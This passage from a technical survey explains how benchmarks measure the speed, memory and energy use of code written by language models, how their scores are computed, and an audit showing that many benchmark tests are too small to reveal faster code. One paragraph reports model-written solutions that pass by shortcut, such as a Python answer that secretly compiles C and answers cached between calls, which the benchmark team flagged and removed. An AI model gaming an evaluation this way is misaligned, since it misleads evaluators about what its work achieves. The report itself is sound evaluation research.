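Measuring memory use also requires separate reference solutions, as Qiu and colleagues point out in explaining why ENAMEL leaves it out. Many fast algorithms save time by storing intermediate results, so the fastest program often doesn't use the least memory. For example, a program can check a list for duplicates in one pass by storing every number already seen, but this needs memory for a second copy of the list. Sorting the list in place takes longer but needs little extra memory. Comparing every pair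 needs almost none, but takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million numbers.

*BEST*, presented at ICML 2026, builds this trade-off into its tasks. Each of its 440 tasks has subtasks with different difficulty levels and resource limits, and experts wrote reference solutions for each subtask that balance speed and memory differently. In the duplicate example, a tight memory limit would rule out storing the numbers, and a tight time limit would rule out comparing pairs. A model therefore has to fit its algorithm to the limits instead of using the same method everywhere.

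*BigO(Bench)* (2025) instead requires the model to solve a problem correctly within a given time or space complexity, such as time proportional to the length of the input. The benchmark's software estimates the complexity by measurement. This avoids having to pick one input size, but measured growth can mislead. Qiu and colleagues considered fitting a curve to run times for ENAMEL but doubted that it would work in general, giving the example of a primality test whose run time grows roughly with the 12th power of the number's length. On any practical input, that looks much like exponential growth.

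## Measuring time, memory and energy reliably

Even with a demanding input, noisy measurements can put two programs in the wrong order. When Rua and colleagues built PerfArena, they had planned to use the run times that LeetCode's judge reports, which would have avoided a long measuring campaign. To check those run times, they submitted each program five times. For the 1,268 programs that the judge accepted every time, the longest reported run time was typically 1.26 times the shortest, and in the worst case 8.5 times.

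The differences between models are not much larger. On the same problems, programs by the slowest of PerfArena's 13 models take 1.61 times as long, on average, as programs by the fastest. The team therefore stopped using the judge's timings and built its own measuring system. But it had used the judge's run times to help choose PerfArena's 99 problems, so some of the difference between "fast" and "slow" submissions may be noise.

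### Why one program gives different times

A program shares its machine with the operating system and with other software, and its speed also depends on what the machine did just before. These are the main causes of variation and the usual remedies:

| Cause | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling and other programs | The operating system pauses the program to run something else | Use a dedicated machine, run one program at a time, repeat |
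| Caches | The first run fetches data from slow storage, and later runs find it in fast memory | Discard the first run |
| Processor speed | The chip runs faster under some loads and slows down when it gets hot | Fix the speed, or repeat the measurement |
| Start-up | The language and its libraries load before the program does any work | Start the clock afterwards, or make the run much longer |
| Just-in-time compilation | Languages such as Java and C# translate code into machine instructions while it runs, so early calls are slow | Call the program many times before timing it |

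*COFFE* reports that the developers of PIE, a benchmark for speeding up existing programs, found that two timings of one program in the same environment could differ by a factor of 1.91. *FasterPy* (2025) ran PIE's timing program three times over the full dataset, and the order of the programs by speed was nearly random from one run to the next. *FasterPy*'s improved version starts the clock immediately before the code under test and stops it immediately after. With this version, the average standard deviation between runs fell from 0.1731 to 0.0919, and the order became consistent.

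### Counting instructions instead of seconds

Wall-clock time, the time that passes between the start and end of a run, is what users notice, but it includes every disturbance in the table. EvalPerf and COFFE count machine instructions instead, which modern processors can do with little effect on the program's speed. *COFFE* justifies this with a standard equation:

CPU time = instruction count × clock cycles per instruction × length of a clock cycle

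The argument is that only the instruction count depends on the program, while the other two terms depend on the machine. *COFFE* ran human-written solutions 12 times each and dropped the highest and lowest readings. Run times had a standard deviation of 2.37% to 5.65% of the average, depending on the source of the tasks. For instruction counts it was 0.003% to 0.005%, about a thousand times smaller.

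However, the second term depends partly on the program. Suppose a program executes 6 billion instructions on a processor that runs 3 billion cycles a second. At half a cycle per instruction, it takes one second. If the program jumps around in memory so that the processor keeps waiting for data, the average might rise to one cycle per instruction, and the program would take two seconds with the same instruction count. Instruction counts also don't reflect the time saved by parallelism. A program that splits its work across four processor cores executes at least as many instructions as it would on one core, but the user may wait only about a quarter as long.

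*COFFE* reports correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 between instruction count and run time. This supports using instruction count in place of run time for small Python programs, but it is weak evidence that the two measures rank similar programs in the same order. When some programs do a thousand times as much work as others, the measures will correlate strongly even if they rank similar programs differently.

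Instruction counts vary between machines too, so both benchmarks run their reference solutions on the same machine as the generated programs. Liu and colleagues tested EvalPerf with three models on a workstation, a server and two desktops, one of which had both fast and slow cores. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 89.9 and 90.7, and CodeLlama-70B between 78.8 and 79.4. Each score's standard deviation across the four machines was at most 0.4% of its average, and the three models ranked in the same order on every machine. Some of this stability comes from the scoring, because a program's EvalPerf score depends only on which reference solutions it beats.

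Another option is to simulate the processor in software, as PIE does. A simulator can give the same measurements on any computer and can model a chip the evaluator doesn't own. Liu and colleagues rejected simulation for EvalPerf because it is often much slower than running the program, may not match real performance, and is awkward to set up for Python.

### PerfArena's measuring procedure

PerfArena measures real time, so it has to deal with the noise directly. For each program written for a LeetCode problem, it does the following:

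1. LeetCode's judge checks whether the program is correct. PerfArena measures only programs that pass.
2. If the language needs compiling, PerfArena compiles the program in advance with fixed settings, so compilation does not count towards the run time.
3. A dedicated machine with a two-core Intel processor measures one program at a time. It refuses to start while any core is more than 60% busy.
4. For each test case, a small wrapper program called a harness calls the solution repeatedly for 0.45 seconds, which is 30% of a 1.5-second budget. These warm-up calls don't count.
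5. The harness keeps calling the solution for the remaining 1.05 seconds, counts the completed calls, and divides the time by that number.
6. PerfArena repeats the time and energy measurements seven times.
7. It records peak memory in a separate pass, so that tracking memory does not disturb the timing.

The repeated calls matter because one call may last only microseconds. If a call takes 5 microseconds, about 210,000 of them fit into the measured 1.05 seconds. A one-millisecond interruption would make a single call look 200 times slower, but it would add only 0.1% to the whole period. For a typical program, the seven repetitions have a standard deviation of 1.3%, so the 95% confidence interval for the average is about ±1.2%.

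Calling a function thousands of times on the same input can distort the measurements. A compiler may skip the work if nothing uses the results, so the harness combines every result into a checksum. A solution may also store its answers and look them up on later calls. Rua and colleagues found 31 such solutions among 8,720. On one problem, a call took 31 nanoseconds in Java, where the harness reuses the same solution object, and 2.5 microseconds in C++, where it creates a new one each time. When the team created a new object for every call in Java, C# and Python, the solutions that stored answers typically ran 30 times slower. There were too few of them to change the models' ranking much.

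The warm-up is also a compromise. When the team tripled the time budget for a sample of GPT-6 Astra's programs, the time per call typically changed by 0.8%. In C# it typically fell by 3.1%, and by as much as 9.1%, so the just-in-time compiler was still improving the code when the normal measurement began. No model moved more than one place in the speed ranking when the team repeated the test on C# programs from all 13 models.

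Programs for PerfArena's ten compute-heavy tasks run long enough that it times them whole, including start-up, after one discarded run. It first checks that they are correct, but on smaller inputs than it uses for timing. When the team compared outputs at full size, 733 of 735 accepted programs were right. The other two, both written by Grok 4.6, simulate the motion of planets and start Jupiter in slightly the wrong place. The error is too small to fail the short test, but after 15 million steps it exceeds the allowed difference.

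A program can also give the right answer without doing the intended work. One Python solution by Claude Opus 5.5 compiled and ran C code, and was 64 times faster than the next fastest solution. If a solution runs at least twice as fast as the median of the others, PerfArena flags it for human review. The team removed the C solution, four similar shortcuts and the two faulty simulations from the speed rankings.

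### Peak memory and total memory

Peak memory determines whether a program fits on a phone or within the fixed limit of a server. Total memory, which also depends on how long a program holds its memory, matters more when many programs share a machine. A program that briefly needs 500 megabytes may have a higher peak but a lower total than one that holds 100 megabytes for a minute.

The two benchmarks also record memory differently. PerfArena reads the highest value that the operating system's kernel recorded for the process, so it catches even a very short peak. Huang and colleagues sample memory use at intervals for EffiBench because they need repeated readings to calculate total memory, but sampling can miss a short peak. A profiler that took a reading every tenth of a second would get only about four readings from a program lasting 0.37 seconds, the average for GPT-4's programs in EffiBench.

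Peak memory is much steadier than run time. Across the five submissions to LeetCode's judge, the largest peak was typically 1.05 times the smallest and never more than 1.07 times. PerfArena therefore measures peak memory only once. In a pilot with five readings per program, a single reading typically differed from the average by 0.1% in TypeScript and 1% in C++. Readings varied more in Java and C#, where one in 20 was more than about 6% or 7% from the average.

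### Energy

Energy is power multiplied by time, so a program that draws 14 watts for two seconds uses 28 joules. Evaluators usually read it from Intel's Running Average Power Limit (RAPL) counters, which track the processor's energy use. On machines without these counters, software estimates energy from a model of the hardware's power use. A few studies use external power meters.

RAPL's counters update about once a millisecond, which is too slow to measure short programs. *EnCoDe* (2026), which predicts the energy use of blocks of code, reports that readings for work lasting under a millisecond varied by more than 110%, and that four or five runs out of ten registered no energy. The update interval adds an error of at most 0.1% over PerfArena's 1.05-second period.

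PerfArena reads the counters through CodeCarbon, a software tool that adds a constant 10 watts for memory on the team's machine. Rua and colleagues subtract this estimate. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) points out that CodeCarbon can't measure individual processor cores, so on a shared machine it attributes the energy used by other people's programs to the program under test. Using a dedicated machine avoids this.

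In PerfArena, measuring energy adds little to measuring run time. The models' energy ranking closely follows their speed ranking, with correlations of 0.91 on the LeetCode problems and 0.97 on the ten larger programs. This is partly because, on the LeetCode problems, CodeCarbon measures the whole harness process, and PerfArena assigns the timed period a share of the energy equal to its share of the time. If the solution drew more power than the start-up phase, this calculation would hide it. But the larger programs need no such split, and their correlation is even higher. Programs that use several cores heavily, or a graphics processor, could be fast and still use a lot of energy.

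Energy figures from different studies are hard to compare. *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (2026), a systematic review, found that studies use different tools and settings. Only one of the selected studies tested programs on two hardware platforms.

### How many runs are enough

*Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* notes that performance engineers commonly recommend at least 30 runs when comparing run times. The benchmarks use far fewer:

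| Benchmark | Runs per measurement | Measure of speed |
|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1 | Run time |
| Mercury | 1 | Run time |
| EvalPerf | 5 | Instruction count |
| ENAMEL | 6 | Run time |
| PerfArena | 7 | Run time |
| COFFE | 12, without the highest and lowest | Instruction count |

The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. If single timings have a standard deviation of 5%, close to what *COFFE* found for HumanEval's solutions, the difference between two single timings has a standard deviation of about 7%. Two equally fast programs will then appear more than 7% apart about a third of the time. Averaging six runs of each program reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 3%, and averaging 30 runs reduces it to 1.3%.

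Running each program only once is a serious problem when deciding whether one program beats another. It is less of a problem for a model's average over hundreds of tasks, because the errors partly cancel out. EvalPerf's five runs are also less of a weakness than they may seem, because repeated instruction counts differ by at most a few hundred, according to Liu and colleagues, and most of EvalPerf's programs execute billions of instructions.

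A small number of runs gives a more reliable estimate if one bad reading can't distort the result. For ENAMEL, Qiu and colleagues use the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which averages every pair of timings and takes the median of those averages. If six runs take 99, 100, 100, 101, 102 and 160 milliseconds, their mean is about 110, but the Hodges–Lehmann estimate is 101 because the slow run affects only a minority of the pairs.

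More runs take a lot of computing time. *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?* (2025) tested model-written changes to four large Java projects, with 10 one-second warm-up rounds and 50 measured ones for each performance test. The measurements took about 2,800 hours on virtual machines. The team ran the repeated trials one after another to average out passing disturbances. This works for short interruptions, but if a machine is slow for an hour, every trial of one version may fall within that hour. Alternating between the versions would spread the slow period across both.

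Repeating a measurement can't remove a consistent error. EffiBench's figures suggest that its harness loads extra libraries for generated programs but not for the reference solutions. If so, each of 30 runs will include the same unfair difference.

### Rankings on different hardware

Dividing a program's time by a reference solution's time cancels a machine's overall speed, but not the effects of features such as a larger cache or extra cores, which may help one program more than the other. This may partly explain why EffiBench's normalised times shift between environments. Huang and colleagues call the ranking of models rather stable because a statistical test found no significant difference between environments, but that is weak evidence that there is none.

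PerfArena keeps a separate ranking for each type of hardware. A new machine can join an existing ranking only if it has the same hardware and operating system, and if its median time and energy on a fixed test program are within 5% of the first machine's. So far, all of PerfArena's published measurements come from one machine. Rua and colleagues let its processor change speed, as it would in ordinary use, and warn that the rankings may hold only for comparable hardware.

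## Turning measurements into one score

An evaluator has hundreds of run times or instruction counts for each model, on tasks that may take microseconds or minutes. If these were added up, the total would depend mostly on the few longest tasks. Evaluators therefore compare each program with other solutions to the same task and combine the comparisons into one number. The way they combine them can change which model ranks higher.

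### Why average speed-ups mislead

The obvious comparison is the speed-up, the reference solution's time divided by the program's time, so that 2 means twice as fast. Liu and colleagues use an invented example in the EvalPerf paper to explain why they do not average speed-ups. Suppose model A's programs are 2 times slower than model B's on 99 tasks and 100 times faster on one. A's average speed-up over B is

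(99 × 0.5 + 1 × 100) / 100 = 1.495

A therefore appears to write code about 50% faster than B's, although its code is slower on 99 tasks out of 100.

Reversing the comparison gives a contradictory result. B's speed-up over A is 2 on 99 tasks and 0.01 on the other, an average of 1.98, so each model appears faster than the other. A speed-up can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so one huge gain can outweigh many moderate losses. Huge gains do occur, because a better algorithm's advantage grows with the input, as on the Fibonacci task. EffiBench's normalised execution time inverts the ratio, so a single very slow program can dominate the average.

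In *COFFE*, GPT-4o's correct programs for single functions had an average speed-up of 8.28 over the reference solutions, the highest of all the models tested, but 43% of those programs were no faster than the reference.

The geometric mean removes the contradiction. It multiplies the 100 speed-ups together and takes the 100th root, which gives 0.53 for A over B and 1.90 for B over A. These numbers are reciprocals, so both put B ahead. A would need a speed-up of about 6 × 10²⁹ on the single task to draw level with B. However, computing the geometric mean requires a time for every program, and some programs never finish.

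Benchmarks stop programs at a time limit, so if a program reaches the limit, we know only that its real run time is at least that long. Statisticians call such a time right-censored. Qiu and colleagues point out that using the limit as the real time makes slow programs look faster than they are. If the limit is twice the reference solution's time, a program stuck in an endless loop gets a speed-up of 0.5, the same as a program that is half as fast as the reference. When they ranked models by average speed-up instead of their own score, GPT-4 fell from second place to fourth, behind two open models.

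### Position between the fastest and slowest human solutions

Mercury's score, Beyond, places a program's run time on a scale set by human solutions. Du and colleagues collected an average of 18.4 solutions per task from LeetCode and ran them on the same machine as the model's programs. A correct program scores

(slowest human time − program's time) / (slowest human time − fastest human time)

A runtime outside the human range counts as the nearer end of that range, so the score always lies between 0 and 1. A wrong program scores 0. A model's Beyond score is the average over all tasks, with five programs per task.

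The limits prevent one exceptionally fast program from dominating the average. As a result, a model gains nothing by beating the fastest human solution, and a correct program as slow as the slowest human solution scores the same as a wrong one.

The Beyond score depends on where a program's runtime falls between those of the slowest and fastest human solutions, so it isn't a percentile. Du and colleagues nevertheless call it a "runtime-percentile-weighted Pass score", and in their illustration a program with a score of 86.18% is faster than 86.18% of the human solutions. Suppose five human solutions take 100, 110, 120, 130 and 1,000 milliseconds, and a model's program takes 200. The program is faster than one of the five human solutions, or 20%, but the formula gives (1,000 − 200) / (1,000 − 100), or 89%. Without the slowest human solution, the program would be slower than all the others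 and score 0.

The two calculations agree only when human run times are spread evenly between the fastest and the slowest. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this and that real run times are more complicated. If most submissions to a task have similar run times and a few are very slow, as seems likely on a site open to beginners, Beyond will be higher than a true percentile. A task can also qualify for Mercury with only two human solutions, in which case those two alone set the scale.

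Wrong programs score 0, so a model's Beyond can't exceed the percentage of its programs that pass. Du and colleagues report the gap between the two figures as a sign of inefficiency, but the gap also grows with the number of correct programs. For DeepSeek-Coder-33B, 67.0% of programs passed and Beyond was 48.5, a gap of 18.5 points. For the much smaller StarCoder2-3B, 43.1% passed and Beyond was 33.4, a gap of 9.7. Dividing Beyond by the pass rate gives an average score per correct program of 0.72 for DeepSeek-Coder-33B and 0.77 for StarCoder2-3B, so the two models were much closer in efficiency than the gaps suggest.

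### Rank among earlier models' solutions

EvalPerf's differential performance score (DPS) depends on how many earlier solutions a program beats. Liu and colleagues group the correct solutions to each task into clusters of similar speed. They use the slowest solution in each cluster to represent it, and calculate the share of solutions that are in that cluster or a slower one. A new program's score is the share for the fastest cluster whose representative it beats, or 0 if it beats none.

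Here is a task with four clusters. EvalPerf compares instruction counts, but seconds are easier to follow:

| Cluster | Representative's time (s) | Cumulative share of solutions | Cumulative share of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 40 | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 90% | 75% |
| 4 (fastest) | 5 | 100% | 100% |

A program that takes 8 seconds is faster than the representatives of the first three clusters, so its DPS is 90%. Liu and colleagues also define a normalised version, DPS_norm, which counts every cluster equally however many solutions it holds. The program's DPS_norm is 75%.

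The score rises in steps. A program that takes 10.5 seconds scores 30%, while one that takes 9.5 or 5.5 seconds scores 90%. Because instruction counts are steady, measurement noise should rarely change a program's score.

The two versions can rank different models first. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest DPS, 91.5 against 89.9 for the small open model DeepSeekCoder-6.7B-Instruct. On DPS_norm, the small model led, 81.4 to 79.9. Most correct solutions fall in the slower clusters, so a program can be faster than the great majority of them and still miss the fastest cluster. Such a program gets a high DPS but a noticeably lower DPS_norm.

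Neither version includes incorrect programs. For each task, Liu and colleagues average the scores of a model's first ten correct programs, then average over the tasks the model solved. StarCoder-7B had a higher DPS than CodeLlama-70B-Instruct (83.2 versus 79.2), although its pass@1 on EvalPerf's tasks was lower (63.3% versus 81.7%). As with EffiBench's averages, StarCoder's lead may only mean that it solved easier tasks, so in their main results Liu and colleagues compare models two at a time on the tasks both solved.

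A DPS of 100% is not a very high standard. The reference solutions came from 21 open models available in 2024, so a perfect score means only that a program is faster than nearly everything those models wrote.

### Time left before the limit

ENAMEL's score, eff@k, extends pass@k from correctness to speed and avoids the problem of right-censored times. Qiu and colleagues score a correct program at each of ENAMEL's levels of input size by how much of the time limit it leaves unused, compared with the expert's solution:

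level score = max(T − t, 0) / (T − t_expert)

Here t is the program's slowest time at that level, t_expert is the expert's slowest time at the same level, and T is the time limit, set at twice the expert's slowest time across all levels. The program's overall score is the weighted average of its level scores, with weights of 3, 3 and 4 for levels 1 to 3. A wrong program scores 0.

In this invented example, the expert's slowest test takes one second, so the limit is two seconds:

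| Level | Weight | Expert's time (s) | Program's time (s) | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 / 1.8 = 0.83 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 / 1.4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.0 | Stopped at 2.0 | 0 |

The program's score is (3 × 0.83 + 3 × 0.50 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 0.40. The level 3 score is 0 whether the program would have needed 2.1 seconds or run forever, because no time is left in either case. The unknown part of a right-censored time therefore doesn't affect the score.

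With the times in this example, a program that takes twice as long as the expert's at every level scores 0.44, not 0.5, and one that takes ten times as long scores 0. HumanEval's reference solutions score 0.455 on ENAMEL, partly because some of them are wrong or exceed the time limit. A program faster than the expert's can score above 1. For example, the Fermat test for primes scored 1.25 on random inputs.

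Absolute scores also depend on the settings. GPT-4 Turbo's eff@1 was 0.421 with a limit of 1.5 times the expert's time, 0.470 with the standard limit of twice that time, and 0.541 with 3.5 times. Increasing the weight of level 1 from 1 to 5 raised the score from 0.428 to 0.498. Qiu and colleagues encourage users to keep the standard settings.

To get from single programs to a model's score, Qiu and colleagues define eff@k as the expected score of the best of k programs sampled for a task, averaged over all tasks. As with pass@k, they draw a larger number n of programs and average over every possible group of k. If e(r) is the r-th lowest of the n scores, the estimate is

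eff@k = Σ [C(r−1, k−1) / C(n, k)] × e(r), for r from k to n

The fraction in the formula is the share of groups of k programs in which the r-th lowest score is the highest. Suppose three programs score 0, 0.5 and 0.8, and k is 2. The three pairs have best scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, so eff@2 is their average, 0.70. The formula gives the same result: 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.70. If every score were either 0 or 1, the formula would reduce to the one for pass@k.

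Qiu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased and that its variance is at most k/n times that of a single group. With 100 programs per task from Llama 3 70B, the standard deviation of eff@10 fell from 0.25 to 0.08.

### Counting programs that beat the reference

COFFE's score, efficient@k, is simpler. It uses the formula for pass@k but counts only correct programs that need fewer instructions than the best reference solution. If a model writes ten programs for a task, and six are correct but only three of those beat the reference, its pass@1 is 0.6 and its efficient@1 is 0.3.

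Efficient@k is easy to interpret, and no single program can distort it. However, it counts a correct program 1% slower than the reference the same as a wrong one, and a program 1% faster the same as one 100 times faster. Steady instruction counts make small differences matter more, because removing one unnecessary line from a reference solution can turn a failure into a success. A model that reproduces the reference exactly should tie with it, and whether its program counts would then depend on the little remaining noise.

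The standard also differs between the two halves of the benchmark. Each single-function task has one reference solution, taken from HumanEval or MBPP and not written for speed. Each whole-file task has about 67 reference solutions, most of them from programming contests, and a program must beat the best of them. The two scores are therefore hard to compare, because a low score on whole files may come partly from the stricter standard rather than from worse code.

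### Ranking models by pairwise wins

In PerfArena, Rua and colleagues compare the models with one another rather than with a fixed human standard, much as a chess federation ranks players from their games. When two models both solve a problem in the same language, they have one "duel" each on run time, energy and peak memory, and the lower value wins. If the values differ by less than the measurement noise, the duel is a tie and each model gets half a win. For run time, the tie margin is 1.7% on the LeetCode problems and 3.7% on the ten larger programs.

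Rua and colleagues then fit a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise wins into a ranking. It gives each model a strength, and the chance that A beats B is

strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If A won 30 of 40 duels against B and there were no other models, A's strength would be three times B's. With more models, the fit finds the strengths that best explain all the duels. This is fairer than counting wins, because models that solve different problems face different opponents.

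PerfArena's leaderboard reports a win probability, which is a model's average chance of beating each of the other models. Suppose models A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. A beats B with probability 4/6 and C with probability 4/5, so its win probability is 73%. B's is 50% and C's is 27%. Removing C from the ranking would lower A's to 67% and B's to 33%, even though no program had changed. A win probability is therefore meaningful only within one set of models.

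A failed task produces no duel, so it doesn't affect a model's ranking. On the ten larger programs, GLM-5.3 Flash solved only 31% of the tasks but had a 61% win probability for run time, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 97% and had a 44% win probability. Rua and colleagues report pass@1 separately, and a reader needs it alongside the win probability.

A duel also shows which model won but not by how much. PerfArena therefore also divides each model's times by those of a reference set and reports the geometric mean of the ratios. The reference set holds the fastest correct program that any of the 13 models wrote for each problem and language. Even GPT-6 Astra, the leader on the LeetCode problems, has a ratio of 1.73, because a different model often wrote the fastest program. Rua and colleagues have frozen the reference set, so adding a new model won't change the older ones' ratios. They left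 out human programs because they found no collection that fitted all their problems.

Two models can be compared directly by dividing the running time of the first model's program by that of the second's on each task both solved, then taking the geometric mean of these ratios. The result doesn't depend on the reference set, and a value of 1.2 means the first model's programs take 20% longer on average.

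Rua and colleagues rank one model above another if it is significantly better on at least one of run time, energy and memory, and significantly worse on none. They don't merge the three measures into one number because a phone app and a cloud service would need different weights. The lower-ranked model would be a poor choice whatever the weights, but two models with different strengths may remain unranked.

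### Which scores can be compared

These scores differ in whether wrong programs count against a model, who wrote the solutions used for comparison, and whether a number from one paper can stand next to a number from another:

| Score | Does a wrong program lower it? | Source of the comparison solutions | Comparable between papers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond | Yes, it counts as 0 | People, through LeetCode | Yes, with the same human solutions |
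| DPS and DPS_norm | No | 21 open models from 2024 | Only on the common set, using the same version |
| eff@k | Yes, it counts as 0 | One human expert | Yes, with the same k, time limit and weights |
| efficient@k | Yes, it counts as a failure | Solutions supplied with older benchmarks | Yes, with the same k and type of task |
| PerfArena's win probability | No | The other models in the ranking | No |

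Leaving wrong programs out of the average can give a better model a lower score. Suppose a model solves two of three tasks with a DPS of 90% on each. A new version scores the same on those two and also solves the third, with a DPS of 30%. Its average falls from 90% to 70%, although it solves one more task and does no worse on the others. If the failure had counted as 0, the average would have risen from 60% to 70%.

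Counting failures as 0, as EffiBench-X also does, mixes correctness with speed. A model that solves every task with an efficiency score of 0.5 and a model that solves half the tasks with a score of 1 both average 0.5, but a user would have good reasons to prefer one. The clearest way to report efficiency is to give pass@1 together with an efficiency score on the common set.

The source of the comparison solutions affects how long a score can separate models. DPS will stop separating them once most write faster code than the 2024 models did, and Beyond can't distinguish between solutions that are faster than the fastest human one. eff@k uses an expert's solutions, which are harder to beat, and its scores can keep rising for code that beats them. PerfArena's win probabilities can't all reach a ceiling because they always average 50%, but for the same reason they can't show whether models as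 a group are improving.

Papers that use the same score may describe it differently. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) defines DPS_norm as the percentage of reference solutions that a program outruns. That is close to the definition of plain DPS, which would be 90% rather than 75% in the example above. *LLM4EFFI* (2025), which reports DPS_norm, Beyond and eff@1, describes DPS_norm as a cumulative share divided by the total number of solutions rather than the number of clusters. It also gives eff@1 a range of 0 to 1 but then explains what a value above 1 means. Both papers may have run the benchmarks' own software, in which case only the descriptions are wrong, but a reader can't tell from the definitions alone.

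Beyond is probably the easiest of these scores to compare across papers, because the benchmark includes the comparison solutions and every evaluator runs them on the same machine as the new programs. For each of two models, Du and colleagues found similar Beyond scores when they limited the programs to a quarter, a half or the whole of a processor core, though this is a narrower test than changing the processor. The score was still in use in 2026, when *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* used Mercury's 256 tasks to measure the efficiency of a new code model and described Beyond as based on percentiles.

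## Checking that an efficiency benchmark detects efficient code

When a model's programs run about as fast as the human reference solutions, either the model writes efficient code or the benchmark can't distinguish efficient from inefficient code. Islam and colleagues (2025) reported that on 298 LeetCode problems that 20 models had all solved, the human solutions averaged 74.16 milliseconds and DeepSeek-V3's programs averaged 75.64. Either explanation could account for this result.

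One way to check whether a benchmark detects efficient code is to run two programs, one of which should be faster, on its tests and see whether their running times differ. Nhat Minh Le and three colleagues at Concordia University in Montreal did this for four benchmarks in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (July 2026).

### The audit

Le and colleagues took 1,538 tasks from EffiBench, ENAMEL, EvalPerf and Mercury and collected two programs for each. The baseline is the reference solution that generated programs have to beat, and the optimised version should run faster. They ran each program 30 times on an otherwise idle desktop computer, using what they describe as the benchmark's own tests, and stopped any run that took longer than 300 seconds.

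Le and colleagues compared the two sets of timings with the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every timing of one program with every timing of the other. With 30 runs each, there are 900 pairs. If the programs are equally fast, the optimised version should have the shorter time in about 450 of them. They called it significantly faster if it had the shorter time in at least about 562 pairs, which would happen by chance less than 5% of the time.

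Cliff's delta measures how consistent the difference is. It is the share of pairs in which the optimised version is faster minus the share in which it is slower, so 700 faster and 200 slower give (700 − 200) / 900 = 0.56. Le and colleagues call a delta of 0.474 or more a large effect. But both measures depend only on which timing in each pair was shorter. A program that is 1% faster in all 900 pairs gets a delta of 1, so a "large" effect can be a tiny speed-up.

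| Benchmark | Tasks | Optimised version significantly faster | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |
| ENAMEL | 164 | 11 | 6.71% |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 16 | 13.56% |
| Mercury | 256 | 11 | 4.3% |
| All | 1,538 | 94 | 6.11% |

Only 94 of the optimised versions were significantly faster, and the average improvement among them was modest, between 6.6% and 27.1%.

Of the 1,538 pairs of programs, 94 passed the 5% threshold. Most of these probably reflect real differences in run time, unless something slowed the machine during all 30 runs of one program. About 77 pairs would pass even if no two programs differed, but 92 of the 94 also had a large effect, which chance would produce in only about one pair in the whole set.

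### Why the differences did not show

Le and colleagues drew a sample of 308 of the 1,444 tasks without a significant improvement. Two of them compared the programs by hand, which took about 1,200 person-hours:

| How the optimised version differs from the baseline | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 15 |
| Refactoring, such as new variable names or reordered conditions | 80 |
| A built-in function replaces hand-written code | 4 |
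| A different data structure | 26 |
| A different algorithm | 183 |

They judged that the changes in the first three rows, 99 tasks in all, have no meaningful effect on speed. In Mercury's task 509, for example, the optimised version only reorders some conditions, and 30 runs of each program showed no significant difference. Mercury times each solution only once, so even if several are equally fast, one will look fastest.

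The third row is debatable, because a built-in function can be much faster than a loop written in Python. Qiu and colleagues give the example of HumanEval's task 98, which asks for a count of the uppercase vowels at even positions in a text. The fast solution depends on a clever use of a built-in function. Averaged over 30 models, pass@1 on this task was 0.50 but eff@1 was 0.03. The sample has only four such tasks, so this hardly changes the totals.

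In the other 209 tasks, the optimised version had a change that could plausibly make it faster, but the inputs were too small to show a speedup. In ENAMEL's task 40, for example, the program must check whether three elements of a list add up to zero. The baseline tries every group of three, while the optimised version goes through the pairs and looks up the third number in a set.

The longest list in the tests that Le and colleagues ran has 6 elements. At that size, the baseline checks at most 20 groups and the optimised version at most 14 pairs. Building and searching a set also takes time, so the optimised version might be slower.

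An EvalPerf task that counts how often each element occurs in a nested list has the same problem. The baseline searches the whole list again for each element, while the optimised version counts everything in one pass. The tests contained only short lists.

Le and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o to classify the changes in the 1,136 tasks outside the sample. On the sample, both models' labels had agreed fairly well with the human labels. DeepSeek-V3.1 classified 76% of the changes as able to affect speed, and GPT-4o classified 74%. These classifications do not show which program is faster, because a different algorithm can also be slower.

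### Writing tests that show the difference

Le and colleagues then built a system of three model agents to write better tests. The first agent writes ten tests per task, in two batches of five, with inputs meant to make inefficient code run longer. The system runs the tests on the baseline. When a test fails, the second agent works out the cause from the error message and the third repairs the test. The system discards tests that still fail after a limited number of rounds.

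One EffiBench problem is to find the longest stretch of a text with no repeated character. Its original tests use texts of at most 10 characters, while one of the new tests uses "ab" repeated 500,000 times. The optimised program and the one it is compared with both take time proportional to the length of the text, so the optimised one is faster only by a constant factor. That difference is far too small to detect on a text of 10 characters.

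The team ran the new tests on 1,345 tasks, leaving out the 94 that had already shown a difference and the 99 without a meaningful change. These are the numbers of tasks on which the optimised version was now significantly faster:

| Benchmark | Tasks re-tested | With DeepSeek-V3.1's tests | With GPT-4o's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 882 | 159 (18%) | 178 (20%) |
| ENAMEL | 138 | 86 (62%) | 82 (59%) |
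| EvalPerf | 97 | 37 (38%) | 38 (39%) |
| Mercury | 228 | 41 (18%) | 44 (19%) |
| All | 1,345 | 323 (24%) | 342 (25%) |

ENAMEL has the highest share, probably because a human expert wrote its optimised versions. The test-writing method from *COFFE* did much worse with the same two models. It found a difference on only 27 of the 1,345 tasks with one model and 6 with the other.

The new tests still showed a difference in only 45% and 49% of the 209 tasks where the hand check had found a promising change. The agents caused some of the misses. In one task, the agent wrote tests for a helper function that the baseline's main function calls. The optimised version has no such helper, so the tests could not run on it.

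Finally, Le and colleagues tested programs by three models against the baselines, with the original tests and with the new ones. The figures are the percentages of the 1,538 tasks on which the model's program was significantly faster than the baseline:

| Model | Original tests | DeepSeek-V3.1's tests | GPT-4o's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.8 | 44.2 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.2 | 25.7 | 26.1 |
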